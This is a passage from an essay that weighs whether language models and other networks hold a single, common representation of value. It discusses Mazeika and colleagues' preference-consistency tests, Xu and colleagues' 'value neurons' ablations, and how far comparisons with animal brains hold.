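A single score per object would fit these choices perfectly, but if researchers silenced both colour circuits, the agent would still prefer crosses and would choose the blue cross over the red ring 88 percent of the time. If the network relied on a single representation of value, silencing that representation would disrupt preferences for both colour and shape.

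### Preferences of language models

Researchers have also tested large language models, the networks behind chatbots, for consistent preferences. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which outcome in a pair they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

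They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of preferring outcome $x$ to outcome $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose three outcomes have averages of 2, 1 and 0, and every variance is 0.5. A language model should then prefer the first to the second 84 percent of the time, the second to the third 84 percent of the time, and the first to the third 98 percent of the time. A good fit thus requires preferences to have consistent strengths and not only a consistent order.

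Larger models' preferences were more decisive, less often circular, and better fitted by the utility model. For the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of them, because two of the eight possible ways to answer three comparisons are circular. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models in a meaningful sense, and that the models are not merely repeating biases in their training data.

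The evidence that models answer consistently is stronger than the evidence that they aren't imitating people. People agree about many outcomes, so a model that reproduced typical human answers would also be consistent, and a larger model might reproduce them more accurately. The test also measures stated preferences, which may not guide what a model does during a task, and its answer format has no option for "no preference". A goal reductionist could accept all the results and say that utilities summarize the models' answers without causing them.

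The case for a common cause would be stronger if changing some preferences also changed others. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a language model so that its utilities matched those of a citizens' assembly. This reduced its political biases, and the change carried over to new scenarios. The preferences seem to have something in common. But retraining can alter much of a network at once, so we cannot conclude from this result that they depend on a single representation.

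### A search for value inside language models

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked inside the networks for signals of value, meaning the chance that a model will go on to answer a question correctly. They trained a probe, a small network that works like a decoder, to predict this chance from the activity of one layer. When they removed the units the probe weighted least, its predictions hardly got worse, even with less than 1 percent of the units left. They call the remaining units "value neurons".

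The probe was only moderately accurate before a model started its answer, but more accurate at the end. Probes trained on different sets of mathematics and science questions relied on some of the same units more often than chance would predict. The models also contained "dopamine neurons", which tracked how each new paragraph of an answer changed the chance of success.

To test whether a model uses the value neurons, the researchers set 1 percent of the units in a layer to zero and gave the model mathematics problems. They did this separately for four layers:

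| Units set to zero | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Random units | 74.6% |
| Units that best predict the next word | 76.4% |
| Units selected by Wanda, a pruning method | 65.8% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |

In another test, removing the value neurons from one layer reduced accuracy on the mathematics problems to 37.0 percent. Accuracy on two sets of factual questions changed little, from 42.6 to 46.2 percent and from 27.2 to 24.2 percent. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that these neurons are specifically related to reward.

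The difference could also come from the length of the answers. If the damage caused an error in 1 percent of steps, a model would still get 99 percent of one-step answers right, but would complete only about 37 percent of 100-step calculations without error. Xu and colleagues also warn that the value neurons may overlap with units that have unusually high activity, so removing them could do damage unrelated to reward. They describe these interventions as preliminary.

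Even if the value neurons represent the chance of a correct answer, that is different from representing a preference, because a model could represent that it will probably solve an equation without representing how much solving it is worth compared with anything else. To find a common currency, researchers would have to test whether the same units represent the worth of unlike outcomes, such as those on Mazeika's list, and whether changing the units' activity changes the model's choices among those outcomes.

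### What the comparison with brains can support

Both sides of this debate draw analogies to biology. Hubinger and colleagues compare training with evolution, though they do not expect the analogy to hold under close scrutiny. AXRP (2023), an interview podcast about AI safety research, describes shard theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

The choice of comparison matters because evolution can change a brain only through DNA, which does not specify every connection. Hubinger and colleagues call this an *information funnel* and suggest that it creates pressure to compress the brain's structure. Training an artificial network sets every weight directly, so it doesn't create this pressure. If human brains have a compact scheme for pursuing many goals, the limits of DNA might be part of the reason. Learning within a lifetime is a closer match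 to training because it changes connections directly, but it starts from reward circuitry shaped by evolution.

Some pressures towards shared structure probably apply to both brains and artificial networks. A learner with limited experience benefits from reusing what it has learned, and both Wójcik's monkeys and networks trained on several tasks came to reuse parts of their codes. Pressure to keep activity or weights small can also matter in both, as it did in Wójcik's and Huang's simulations. But neurons always use energy to fire, whereas an artificial network has an explicit penalty only if its designers add one. Also, a shared code for the facts of a task can serve many different objectives.

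Bodily needs give us a reason to expect a common scale of value in animals, but that reason may not apply to machines. An animal that is both hungry and thirsty has to decide which need to deal with first, and both needs affect the same body. A network that learns one task at a time, like Brown and Young's agents, never has to make such a trade-off. Learning to generalize might therefore lead it to use the same planner or model of the world across tasks without giving it any way to weigh one goal against another. Battista's networks had to weigh different goods, but their rewards already put all the goods on one scale.

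The reward signals differ too. Designers usually give an artificial learner a single number to maximize. Amir and colleagues doubt that this captures drives such as curiosity, play and care for others, and they note recent theoretical work suggesting that some goals cannot be fully expressed as rewards. An animal's motives could therefore be less unified than an artificial learner's, or unified in a different way.

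Physical layout is an even poorer basis for comparison. Long connections in a brain use space and energy, which favors placing cells that work together near each other. In most artificial networks, a connection requires the same resources whichever units it joins. Evidence that value signals are concentrated in the orbitofrontal cortex is therefore little reason to expect a similar concentration in a language model.

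The animal experiments also cover a narrow range of behaviour, often with a single kind of reward. A language model learns from text about almost every human activity, often followed by further training on conversations and problems. Even networks that learn the same task can reach different solutions, so results from a monkey choosing between two juices are weak evidence about how a language model represents its objectives.
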